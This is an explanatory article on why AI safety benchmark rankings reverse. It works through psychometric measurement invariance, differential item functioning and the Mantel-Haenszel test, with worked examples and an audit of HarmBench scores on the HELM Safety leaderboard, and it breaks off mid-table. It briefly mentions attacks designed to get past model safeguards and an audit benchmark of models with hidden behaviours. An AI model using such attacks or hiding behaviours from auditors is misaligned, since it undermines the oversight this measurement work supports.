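# Rank reversals in AI safety benchmarks and what measurement invariance testing reveals

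## What a safety ranking is and how it can reverse

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare how AI models behave when harm is at stake. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmark scores shape pre-deployment testing, procurement guidelines and the model cards that developers publish. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) points out that a developer choosing a model to act as an agent, meaning software that carries out tasks for a user, may compare the candidates on a single safety score.

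That choice is sound only if the order of the models stays the same. Sometimes the model that came first drops to second when the same models are run through different test software or a different grader reads the answers. This is a rank reversal. Psychometricians, who study how to test people, have long faced a similar problem with exams and questionnaires given in several languages or countries. They use measurement invariance testing to decide whether such scores are comparable.

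### From answers to a score

Suppose a laboratory writes 300 harmful requests, such as drafting an email that poses as a bank, forging a prescription, or finding out where a former partner now lives. Each request is an item. The laboratory gives all 300 items to four models and records a 1 when a model refuses and a 0 when it helps.

| Model | Bank email | Forged prescription | Former partner's address | … | Score over 300 items |
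|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 84% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 79% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | … | 71% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | … | 66% |

The grid of ones and zeros, with 4 rows and 300 columns, is called the response matrix. According to *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford's AIMS Lab, every AI evaluation ends in such a table, however elaborate the tasks. A model's score here is the average of its row. Most safety benchmarks work this way. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 166 use pass/fail proportions as their main or only metric, typically with no confidence interval. The average doesn't show which requests a model failed, so two models that fail on entirely different requests can both score 80%.

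Different groups use different terms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It uses "evaluation" for what many researchers call a benchmark, and notes that some people call an item a "sample".

A harness and a judge produce the 1 or 0 for each request. The harness is the software and settings that put items to a model and turn its output into a score. (Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from an "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools.) *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) lists the choices an evaluator has to make before running the model: the wording around each question, the amount of randomness allowed in the answers, the number of worked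 examples the model sees first, the scoring rule, and the numerical precision at which the model runs. It adds that most benchmark papers describe these choices in too little detail.

The judge decides whether a response counts as safe or harmful. It can be a person, a program that searches for set phrases, or another language model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 0 or 1. The paper distinguishes the judge's output from the criterion it stands in for, which is what researchers want to measure, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke a stated policy.

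A ranking's regime is the set of conditions that produced it: the harness, the judge, the benchmark, the language and the kind of model under study. Changing any of these creates a new regime, even if the items stay word for word the same. Stanford AIMS Lab has collected 84 benchmarks in 120 versions, because many of them have several scoring or prompting conditions, each with its own response matrix.

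Evaluators don't always want to solve this by keeping the regime identical for every model. For capability tests, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for the same scoring rules and graders throughout, but accepts different prompts for different models when the aim is to find the best each can do. A model's performance on a prompt that suits it badly gives little idea of what it could do with a better one.

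### From a score to "safer"

Model A scored 84% and model B 79%. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three claims that are often confused when interpreting such scores. The first is that A refused more of these 300 requests under this harness and this judge, which is an indisputable description. The second is that A would also refuse more often on other requests of the same kind, which is an inference from a sample. The third is that A is safer, which is an evaluation and requires a further premise that refusing such requests is a good indicator of safety. Precise measurement does not establish that premise. They observe that one could define an unsafe response as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure it flawlessly, even though the word is not an indicator of safety.

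A construct is the attribute that a score is supposed to reflect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* defines it as a general attribute that nobody can observe directly but that people try to measure through items that depend on it. In the invented benchmark, the construct is the tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is much narrower than safety. Stewart and colleagues divide the step from score to construct into data, a claim and a warrant. The data are the passes and fails, and the claim is that a higher-scoring model refuses more consistently. The warrant connecting them is the assumption that one tendency to refuse drives the answers to all the items. They regard the warrant as the fragile part. If the answer to the forged prescription item depends on one disposition and the answer to the former partner's address item depends on another, the average blends the two.

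A stable ranking doesn't show that a benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, either. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a coding benchmark built from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change from run to run, but the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data, so the scores measure memorization.

### Counting agreement between two rankings

Suppose the laboratory now replaces its judge, a program that looked for phrases such as "I can't help with that", with a language model that reads the whole answer. Models A and C often apologise and then help anyway, so their scores fall the most. The new scores are 76% for A, 78% for B, 60% for C and 64% for D.

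A has changed places with B, and C with D. Under Li and colleagues' strict definition, two models reverse if one scores higher than the other under one configuration and lower under another. A tie under either configuration does not count as a reversal.

Kendall's tau summarises how well two rankings agree by counting pairs. Four models make six pairs. Both judges put A above C, A above D, B above C and B above D, so four pairs agree. They disagree on A against B and on C against D. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total:

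(4 − 2) / 6 ≈ 0.33

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. A tied pair counts as neither agreement nor disagreement, though a common variant, tau-b, adjusts for ties. The measure gives a swap between the top two models the same weight as a swap between the bottom two, although a buyer probably cares only about the top. It also ignores the size of score gaps, so two nearly tied models that switch places lower it as much as two whose scores reverse by a wide margin.

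It is also easy to read too much into tau when comparing only a few models. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, and 4 of those have a tau of 0.67 or more with any given ranking, so a random ranking would look that similar one time in six. Other measures of rank agreement have the same weakness. *Safety, or Just Capability?* reports that an apparent trade-off between agent-safety benchmarks across seven models vanished when the comparison covered 18.

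### Reversals that come from chance

Some reversals need no explanation beyond luck. Take two models whose true pass rates, over all the requests the laboratory might have written, are 70% and 72%. Each model gets its own fresh, independent set of 300 items. The textbook formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for AI tests, gives the standard error of the difference between their scores:

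√(0.70 × 0.30 / 300 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 300) ≈ 0.037

The standard error of the difference between the two scores is 3.7 percentage points, nearly twice the real gap of 2, so the worse model comes out ahead about 29% of the time. If two teams each run this comparison with new items, they will disagree about which model is better about 40% of the time, even if neither makes a mistake. Reducing the chance of a wrong order to below 5% would take about 2,800 items per model.

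Giving both models the same items usually makes the comparison more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares this to exams. If one student scored 50% this year and another scored 60% last year, last year's exam may have been easier. Having both students sit the same exam rules out that explanation. The gain in precision is larger when the same items tend to be hard for both models, because the random choice of items then raises or lowers both scores together, and most of that effect cancels in the difference.

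Wang measured this on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, for many tests, the variance of the paired difference is about the same as the variance of one model's score. For the 70% and 72% models, that means a standard error of about 2.6 points instead of 3.7, and the worse model scores higher about 22% of the time. Testing both models on the same items therefore helps, but 300 items are still far too few to separate these two. Sharing items would not reduce the error if the models' failures were unrelated, and it would increase the error if each model tended to fail where the other passed.

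Language models usually answer with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, warns that one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers per item reduces this part of the error, which Wang found is typically the larger part in paired comparisons. But repeated runs on the same 300 items don't show how much the scores depend on which items were chosen.

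The other complication is that items often come in related groups. A refusal benchmark that presents 30 requests in ten disguises each has 300 items, but perhaps not many more than 30 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage.

### Reversals that survive more data

More items and more runs shrink all of these errors. If the order still flips after that, chance is no longer a good explanation, and there are three others to consider.

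The new regime may measure something else. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures three-year survival under the old treatment but two-year survival under the new one. Enrolling more patients would not make the comparison valid. Likewise, if the laboratory translates its 300 requests into a language that some of the models barely understand, the test partly measures comprehension, and a model that answers with confused but harmless text may pass as safe.

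A ranking can also reverse when the construct stays the same but the instrument scores some models differently. The phrase-matching judge did this when it gave A and C credit for apologies. It would give no credit to a model that declines by changing the subject without using any of the phrases on its list. Two models with the same tendency to refuse then get different scores because they refuse in different ways.

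The last possibility is that the measurement is correct and that model A refuses more often than model B in English but less often in Swahili. The reversal is then an important finding for anyone deploying model A in Kenya, and averaging the two languages to get a stable ranking would hide it.

Total scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, because each can produce the same two rankings. Invariance testing is meant to distinguish them. It uses the response matrix to check, at several levels of strictness, whether the items relate to the construct in the same way under each regime or for each group of models.

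Six cases show where the problem arises. The first is the scores of different developers' models on the refusal benchmark HarmBench, which Stewart and colleagues audited. The second is items that favour particular model families or languages, which *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examine. The third is four benchmarks for AI agents, which *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares on the same twelve models. The fourth is the harness settings that Li and colleagues varied, and the fifth is the judges that Chouldechova and colleagues examined. The sixth is the auditing tools that Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues tried on models with hidden behaviours in *AuditBench* (2026), which ranks methods rather than models.

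## The levels of measurement invariance and when each protects a ranking

If a test is invariant, knowing which groups examinees belong to doesn't help predict their scores once we know how much of the trait they have. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave this idea formal definitions that psychometricians still build on. In Meredith's notation, F(x | w, v) = F(x | w), which means that examinees with the same trait w have the same distribution of scores x whatever their group v. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, warn that invariance makes scores comparable, not equal, so the groups may still have very different averages.

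In psychology, the groups are usually countries, sexes or points in time. With AI benchmarks, they can be sets of models, such as those of two developers, or regimes, such as the English and Swahili versions of the same requests. A ranking depends much more on invariance across sets of models than across regimes.

### Two equations for one item

The factor model treats the score on an item as a straight line. For item j in group g:

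score = intercept + loading × trait + error

Each item can have its own intercept and loading in each group. The intercept is the expected score of an examinee whose trait is zero, and the loading is the number of points each additional unit of the trait adds. The error covers everything else that affected the answer. Nobody can observe the trait, so its scale is a convention. Researchers often put zero at the average of one group and make the unit one standard deviation.

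Suppose the laboratory with the 300 harmful requests sends the forged prescription request to each AI model 20 times and records the percentage of refusals. If the intercept is 60 and the loading is 15, the expected refusal rate is 60% for an average model and 75% for a model one unit above average. For a model three units above average, it would be 105%, which is impossible, so the straight line works only over a limited range.

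For a single pass or fail, item response theory replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. The two-parameter version is:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the latent trait. The difficulty b is the trait level at which an examinee passes half the time, and the discrimination a is how steeply the curve rises around that point. With b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, an examinee at θ = 0.5 passes 50% of the time, one at 1.5 passes 82%, and one at −0.5 passes 18%. If a is 0.5 instead, the examinees at 1.5 and −0.5 pass 62% and 38% of the time, so the item separates strong from weak examinees much less well. In a refusal benchmark, a "difficult" item is one that few models refuse.

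Loadings in one equation correspond to discriminations in the other, and intercepts correspond to difficulties. Meredith connects the two equations by assuming that each pass or fail reflects a hidden continuous score, with a pass when that score crosses a threshold. If the hidden scores follow the factor model with normally distributed errors, the chance of passing follows an S-shaped curve almost identical to the one above. Researchers can therefore test invariance with either equation. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, tried both on mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

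### Configural, metric and scalar invariance

Suppose the laboratory wants to compare models from two developers, P and Q. Each level of invariance requires more of the equation's parameters to be the same for both developers.

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same traits in both groups. Meredith's version requires both groups to have zero loadings in the same places and non-zero loadings with the same signs. Configural invariance would fail if a single tendency to refuse drove all 300 answers from P's models, while Q's models had one tendency for fraud and a separate one for privacy. A "refusal score" would then measure different things in the two groups. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, configural invariance alone does not justify comparing the groups.

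Metric invariance adds equal loadings, so one unit of the trait corresponds to the same number of points in both groups. Celsius and kelvin thermometers have this property. The same warming raises both readings by the same amount, but a place that reads 290 in kelvin isn't necessarily hotter than one that reads 20 in Celsius. With metric invariance, the laboratory can compare relationships, such as whether refusal rises as fast with model size at P as at Q, but it can't yet compare the averages of P and Q.

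Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which puts the zero in the same place. Averages then become comparable. (In *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance*, metric invariance goes by the names "pattern" or "weak" and scalar invariance by "strong".)

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which traits | Nothing yet |
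| Metric | Also the loadings | Relationships between the trait and other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also group averages on the trait |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The same as scalar |

Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied studies skip the strict level because comparing averages doesn't require it. Meredith considered it essential for anyone who uses tests to make decisions, and this disagreement matters for AI models too. Suppose a certificate requires a refusal rate of 90%, and two models both fall short with a true rate of 88%. If chance moves one model's score by about 1 point and the other's by about 3, the steadier model gets the certificate 2% of the time and the noisier one 25% of the time. For pass/fail items, by Meredith's argument, two groups share the same S-shaped curves only if the hidden scores meet the strict standard, since noisier hidden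 scores flatten the curve and look like lower discrimination.

### How researchers test each level

The usual method is to fit the factor model to all the groups at once, then refit it with more parameters set equal across groups each time. The first version lets every loading and intercept differ between groups. The second sets the loadings equal, and the third sets the intercepts equal as well. The versions are nested, meaning each is a special case of the one before, so the fit cannot improve, and the question is how much it worsens at each step.

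The chi-square statistic measures how far the averages and covariances in the data are from those the fitted equations imply, and for a given gap it grows with the sample size. Each new equality adds one degree of freedom, so if the equalities are true, chi-square should rise by about one point for each. A much larger rise is evidence against them.

For example, *Development and validation of the perceived university employment support scale* compares male and female students, 560 in all, on a questionnaire about their university's help with finding work.

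| Version | Chi-square | Degrees of freedom | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 576.5 | 328 | 0.973 | 0.052 |
| Metric | 583.9 | 344 | 0.974 | 0.050 |
| Scalar | 593.1 | 360 | 0.975 | 0.048 |
| Strict | 603.1 | 380 | 0.976 | 0.046 |

Setting the loadings equal added 16 degrees of freedom and raised chi-square by 7.4. Setting the intercepts equal added another 16 and raised it by 9.2. At the usual 5% level, a test would reject equality at either step only if chi-square rose by at least 26.3, so the questionnaire passes both easily.

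The trouble with chi-square is that a large enough sample makes any tiny difference significant. Researchers therefore also look at two indices that depend less on sample size. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the misfit with that of a baseline in which the items have nothing to do with each other, and 1 is a perfect fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom and the examinees, and 0 is a perfect fit. For G groups and N examinees it is:

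√(G × (chi-square − degrees of freedom) / (degrees of freedom × N))

The configural row gives √(2 × 248.5 / (328 × 560)) = 0.052. Both indices penalize extra parameters, so they improve down the table while chi-square gets worse.

By convention, a level holds if CFI falls by less than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by less than 0.015. *Temperament multi-trajectory groups across adolescence* applied both limits. These limits are rules of thumb, and not everyone accepts them. In *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, Meade, Johnson and Braddy simulated data with known violations of invariance and found that a stricter CFI limit of 0.002 worked well. In *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, Putnick and Bornstein (2016) found that studies reporting such indices tend to report higher levels of invariance. The indices may be easier to pass, but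 the pattern could also reflect which results researchers choose to report.

Full invariance is rare in survey data. When a level fails, researchers often look for the items responsible and let their parameters differ between groups. The temperament study did this with one item each for effortful control and frustration. Putnick and Bornstein found such partial invariance in about a third of tests. Some methodologists hold that two items with equal loadings and intercepts are enough to compare averages, and Leitgöb and colleagues cite simulations for and against this. But partial invariance makes only the fitted model's trait estimates comparable. The plain percentage that most safety benchmarks publish still includes the unfair items.

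Newer methods relax the equality constraints themselves. A Bayesian version assumes that loadings and intercepts differ slightly between groups, with the differences centred on zero. This suits comparisons of many countries, where exact equality almost always fails. But Leitgöb and colleagues note that even when such a model fits well, the choice of how much difference to allow can change the rank order of the countries.

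### Unfair items

The levels of invariance describe a whole test. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item. It occurs when examinees from different groups who have the same level of the trait pass the item at different rates.

In uniform DIF, an item favours the same group at every trait level. For example, an item might have a discrimination of 1.2 and a difficulty of 0 for P's models but 0.5 for Q's. The pass rates would then be 23% for P's models and 14% for Q's at θ = −1, 50% and 35% at θ = 0, and 77% and 65% at θ = 1.

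In non-uniform DIF, an item's discrimination differs between groups. Suppose the difficulty is 0 for both developers, but the discrimination is 1.2 for P and 0.4 for Q. At θ = 1, P's models pass 77% of the time and Q's 60%. At θ = −1, P's pass 23% and Q's 40%. The item favours P among strong refusers and Q among weak ones, so anyone who looks only at the average difference may miss the DIF.

One way to look for DIF adds a term to the factor equation:

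score = intercept + loading × trait + β × group + error

If β is not zero, group membership affects the item directly, not only through the trait. Leitgöb and colleagues say that this approach needs fewer examinees than fitting separate equations for each group. Its standard form assumes equal loadings, so it detects only uniform DIF. To detect non-uniform DIF, researchers must add a trait-by-group interaction term.

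According to Meredith, item bias probably comes from traits that the test's designers weren't interested in. For example, refusing to forge a prescription depends on recognising the drug's name as well as on a tendency to refuse. If Q's models know less pharmacology, they will refuse this item less often than P's models with the same tendency to refuse. Such a trait can be unimportant overall and still produce clear evidence of DIF. Stewart and colleagues audit HarmBench for items of this kind across developers.

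### The Mantel-Haenszel test

The best-known check for uniform DIF compares examinees only with others who have a similar total score, and it doesn't need a fitted curve. Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published it in 1959 for studies of disease, and testing organisations later adopted it for exams.

Suppose there are 120 AI models, 60 fine-tuned from P's base model and 60 from Q's. On the former partner's address item, 32 models from each family refuse, so the item looks perfectly fair. The laboratory now sorts the models into three bands by total score and counts again:

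| Total score | P refuses (A) | P helps (B) | Q refuses (C) | Q helps (D) | A × D / N | B × C / N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 | 18 | 2 | 8 | 2.40 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 12 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 3.30 | 1.80 |
| High | 8 | 2 | 21 | 9 | 1.80 | 1.05 |
| Sum | 32 | 28 | 32 | 28 | 7.50 | 3.75 |

Each band contains 40 models (N = 40). P's models refuse this item more often than Q's in every band: 40% against 20% in the low band, 60% against 45% in the middle band, and 80% against 70% in the high band. The overall rates match only because more of Q's models are in the high band.

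The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the bands:

Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N) = 7.50 / 3.75 = 2.0

A ratio of 1 would mean no uniform DIF. Here the odds of refusing are twice as high for P's models as for comparable models from Q.

To judge whether chance could explain this, the laboratory works out how many of P's models would refuse in each band if the family made no difference. That expected number E is (A + B)(A + C) / N, or 10.5, 10.5 and 7.25, which adds up to 28.25 against the 32 that actually refused. The variance V in each band is (A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D) / (N²(N − 1)), and the three variances add up to 5.84. The test statistic is:

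(|ΣA − ΣE| − ½)² / ΣV = (3.75 − 0.5)² / 5.84 ≈ 1.8

The statistic has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level, so with 120 models, even a doubling of the odds could easily be due to chance. With three times as many models in the same proportions, the statistic would reach 6.7.

The test can miss an item that favours P in the low band and Q in the high band, because the two effects can cancel. It also relies on the total score, which is an imperfect measure of the trait. *Beyond Scalar Invariance* (Sočan, 2026) cites an older finding that matching on observed scores distorts the estimate of bias when the groups' true averages differ.

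### Why a shared change can't reverse the expected order

When a laboratory changes its harness or translates its requests, intercepts and loadings will almost certainly change, but this alone does not imply that the ranking could change too.

Suppose one trait drives all the items. Adding the factor equation over the items gives the expected total score of a model, in the form that Sočan uses:

expected total = sum of intercepts + trait × sum of loadings

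Now take two models with the same intercepts and loadings, and subtract:

difference in expected totals = (trait of model 1 − trait of model 2) × sum of loadings

When two models share the same intercepts and loadings, the intercepts cancel out of the difference between their expected totals. The model with more of the trait therefore has the higher expected total as long as the loadings sum to a positive number. The intercepts and loadings may differ under a new regime, but the order stays the same if both models again share them and the loadings still have a positive sum. The order also holds for the S-shaped curves when every discrimination is positive, because the chance of passing each item then rises with the trait, and so does the expected total, whatever the difficulties are.

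A ranking can be stable without invariance across regimes. If two models have traits of 1.0 and 0.8, and score = 50 + 10 × trait, they score 60 and 58. A stricter judge that lowers both intercepts by 10 gives 50 and 48, and a regime that halves the loading for both gives 55 and 54. The order is the same in all three regimes, but the scores aren't comparable across them, since a 55 in one can reflect a higher trait than a 58 in another.

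A ranking can reverse when invariance fails across models. If the new regime raises only the second model's intercept by 3, the scores become 60 and 61 and the order reverses, although neither trait has changed. The loadings are still equal here, so metric invariance doesn't protect a ranking. Scalar invariance does, at least for expected scores driven by one trait. Unequal loadings can also reverse the order. If the intercepts are equal but the second model's loading is 13 instead of 10, it scores 60.4 against the first model's 60. Two models with traits of 0.2 and 0.0 and the same pair of loadings would score 52 and 50, in the right order, so unequal loadings may reverse one pair of models but not another.

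In practice, it's enough for the sums to match. If one item favours P by 3 points and another favours Q by 3, the total is fair to both, but it stops being fair if someone drops or reweights either item.

Noise can also reverse the order of two models, and a shared change can make this more likely. In the earlier example, the models were 2 points apart with a standard error of 2.6 points. Halving the loading shrinks the gap to 1 point and raises the chance that the worse model scores higher from 22% to 35%. Very easy items can shrink the gap even more. On an item with discrimination 1 and difficulty 0.9, models with traits of 1.0 and 0.8 differ by 5 percentage points. If the difficulty falls to −4, both pass more than 99% of the time and the gap is about 0.15 points. The expected order is unchanged, but a benchmark of such items would need an enormous number of them to show it.

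A model's trait may really change between regimes. If the first model's tendency to refuse falls to 0.7 in Swahili and the second's stays at 0.8, they score 57 and 58.

The remaining assumption is that the benchmark measures a single trait. Suppose refusing fraud and protecting privacy are separate traits. Model A's levels are 1 for fraud and 0 for privacy, and model B's are 0 and 1. A benchmark that weights fraud at 0.7 and privacy at 0.3 gives A a score of 0.7 and B a score of 0.3. Exchanging the weights reverses the scores. This reversal comes entirely from the mix of items. In both benchmarks, each item measures the traits in the same way for both models, so an invariance test across models that allowed for both traits would find nothing wrong.

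When scores depend on two traits, changing the traits' weights can reverse the order of two models only if each model is better on one trait. A model with traits (1.0, 0.8) beats one with (0.6, 0.5) under any positive weights because it is ahead on both. A and B are an extreme case of a pair that can reverse, and their order changes exactly where the weights are equal.

### Anchor items

The example in which one model's intercept rose by 3 assumed that everyone knew its trait was still 0.8. A laboratory sees only the score of 61, which fits a trait of 0.8 with a bias of 3 points just as well as a trait of 1.1 with no bias. More items help only if the bias differs between them. For any item:

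intercept + loading × (trait + 0.3) = (intercept + 0.3 × loading) + loading × trait

On the left, the group has 0.3 more of the trait. On the right, the trait is unchanged and the item favours the group by 0.3 times the item's loading. If every item favours the group in this way, the two descriptions produce identical data, so testing cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this an identification problem.

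When bias differs across items, we still need an assumption to tell which items are biased. Suppose four items each have a loading of 10, and Q's models score 12 points higher than P's on the first item and the same on the other three. Two explanations fit these data perfectly. The more obvious one is that the first item favours Q. But Q's models may instead have 1.2 more of the trait, in which case the first item is fair and the other three are each biased against Q by 12 points.

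Researchers choose between them by picking anchor items that they assume are fair and judging the other items against those. If an unfair item serves as the anchor, the fair items look biased. The alignment method relies on most loadings and intercepts being the same across groups and only a few differing, which favours the obvious reading of the four items. The Mantel-Haenszel test matches examinees on the total score, so using it in effect means assuming that the items are fair on balance. More generally, Meredith notes that some kinds of bias can't be distinguished from natural differences between groups.

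This limits what the tests can do for safety benchmarks. Suppose a judge misreads Q's polite style of refusal as compliance and takes the same number of points off every item. If the loadings are equal, Q's models will look less safe, but no item will stand out. A DIF analysis that flags no items therefore doesn't show that the judge is unbiased. Checking for this bias requires comparing the judge's verdicts with evidence from outside the response matrix, such as experts' rulings on a sample of the answers.

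### Comparing single models by total score

Scalar invariance guarantees that a model with more of the trait has a higher expected score. Leaderboard readers infer the trait from the score, and Sočan argues that scalar invariance doesn't guarantee that this inference is correct. The European Federation of Psychologists' Associations and others have treated scalar invariance as sufficient for comparing raw scores. Sočan's proof concerns individuals from different groups who have the same total score, and ranking individual AI models by their totals is a comparison of that kind.

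Sočan calls the missing property person comparison invariance. It holds when examinees with the same total score have the same expected trait level, whichever group they come from. In addition to scalar invariance, this requires the groups to have the same average trait level and the same omega. Omega is the squared correlation between the total score and the trait, so it is 1 for a score without noise and lower for a noisier one.

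The reason is regression to the mean. A high score is usually partly luck, so the best estimate of the trait lies somewhere between the score and the average of the examinee's group. If the groups have different averages, the same score leads to different estimates. Let κ be the average trait of Q's models when the average for P's is zero, and let C be the total score converted to trait units. The expected trait of a model from Q exceeds that of a model from P with the same score by:

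κ × (1 − omega of Q) + (omega of Q − omega of P) × C

Suppose omega is 0.8 for both developers and κ is 0.5. A model from P scores 60 on the scale 50 + 10 × trait, and a model from Q scores 59.5. The trait estimate is 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.80 for P's model and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86 for Q's model. The model with the lower score probably has more of the trait, even though every item is fair.

The effect is often small with real questionnaires. Sočan reanalysed responses to a ten-item resilience scale, scored from 0 to 40, from people with higher and lower levels of education. Scalar invariance held. The more educated group averaged 0.34 standard deviations higher and had an omega of 0.79, against 0.84 for the other group. Comparisons between the groups were off by more than 0.2 standard deviations only for people who scored 12 or lower. Sočan's formula treats item scores as continuous, so it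 is approximate for benchmarks that record only passes and fails.

Rankings are less secure when AI models are nearly tied, because omega depends on how much the examinees differ as well as on the length of the test. Suppose chance moves each model's score by about 2.6 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, omega is 100 / (100 + 6.8), or 0.94, and the group average hardly matters. If the benchmark compares only leading models and their true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, omega falls to 4 / (4 + 6.8), or 0.37. The best estimate of a model's trait then depends more on its developer's average than on its own score. Two models from the same developer share that average, so the one with the higher score still has the higher expected trait.

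## HarmBench scores compared across developers

Stewart and colleagues ran the Mantel-Haenszel test on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to check whether OpenAI and Anthropic models pass its items equally often when they have the same tendency to refuse. They took the models' answers from HELM Safety, a leaderboard that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes.

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, built the leaderboard from five datasets and averaged them into one score. HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests and AnthropicRedTeam consist of harmful requests. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Docker process (a piece of running software), and BBQ is a multiple-choice test of social bias. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes the leaderboard among its safety benchmarks, and the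 Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, used it to compare AI companies:

| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other four | HELM Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

HarmBench accounts for almost all the differences in the last column. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are level on the other four datasets, so OpenAI's small lead over Anthropic comes entirely from HarmBench. If HarmBench items favour one of these two developers, the top of the ranking is in doubt.

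### Why the other datasets couldn't be tested

A dataset is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. Stewart and colleagues found pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 for SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest, compared with 0.67 for HarmBench.

The requests probably explain much of this. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* describes the dataset of that name as 100 blunt requests about severe harms such as self-harm and violence, and Kaiyom and colleagues included it as a rough lower bound that any safe model should clear. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Anthropic Red Team*, HELM reuses prompts from old conversations in which people tried to draw out harmful answers. Those people could adjust their approach to the model they were testing, but the reused prompts stay the same for each new model. Kaiyom and colleagues already warned of saturation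 in 2024.

A saturated dataset can still separate its best and worst models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models in HELM data scored above 0.95 on AnthropicRedTeam, compared with 19 on HarmBench. On 1,000 items, a model scoring 0.957 still fails 43 and a model scoring 0.999 fails 1. Saturation does make single items hard to examine. At a pass rate of 93%, only five or six of 81 models fail a typical item, and perhaps two of those come from OpenAI or Anthropic. Two failures are too few to show whether an item favours one of these developers.

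Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* also marks the benchmark as saturated. In the audit, OpenAI's models averaged 0.866 and Anthropic's averaged 0.889. The newest models in the audit date from November 2025, so scores may vary even less among current models.

### The response matrix

The audit used HELM Safety version 1.17.0, which listed 87 models in June 2026, and excluded six that lacked complete item-level data, leaving 81. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, judged each answer on a five-point scale, and HELM averaged their scores. Stewart and colleagues instead counted an answer as a pass only if both judges gave it a perfect score. An answer that one judge marked down by a single point therefore counted as a failure, the same as full compliance with a harmful request. Two of HarmBench's 400 items dropped out under this rule, leaving 398.

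Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, divided the text items into three types:

- Standard items (199 of the 398) are short, direct requests, such as one for a program that secretly records keystrokes.
- Contextual items (99) come with background material. One gives a voter's age, job and hobbies and asks for a personal email persuading her that an election was rigged.
- Copyright items (100) ask the model to reproduce protected text.

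The original HarmBench wraps these requests in attacks designed to get past a model's safeguards and judges the answers with its own programs. HELM gives models the requests directly and uses its own judges. The audit's results therefore apply to HELM's version, and Stewart and colleagues note that the original scoring could produce a different pattern.

### One trait or three

Before comparing developers, Stewart and colleagues asked whether a single tendency to refuse could account for all the answers. They first computed the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix between items, which measure how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. If a single trait explained the answers, only the first eigenvalue should be larger than in random data with the same pass rates, but several were. This check is rough because differences in difficulty between pass/fail items can also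 produce more than one large eigenvalue.

In the main test, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers, fitted IRT models to the rest, and predicted the hidden answers. They repeated this with five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fitted model gave to the actual answer. Lower scores are better. Predicting 50% every time scores 0.69, and predicting the overall pass rate of 67% every time scores about 0.63.

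| Fitted model | Log-loss on hidden answers |
|---|---|
| One trait, equal discriminations | 0.330 |
| One trait, discriminations vary | 0.470 |
| One trait, discriminations vary, with a floor | 0.322 |
| Three traits, equal discriminations | 0.263 |
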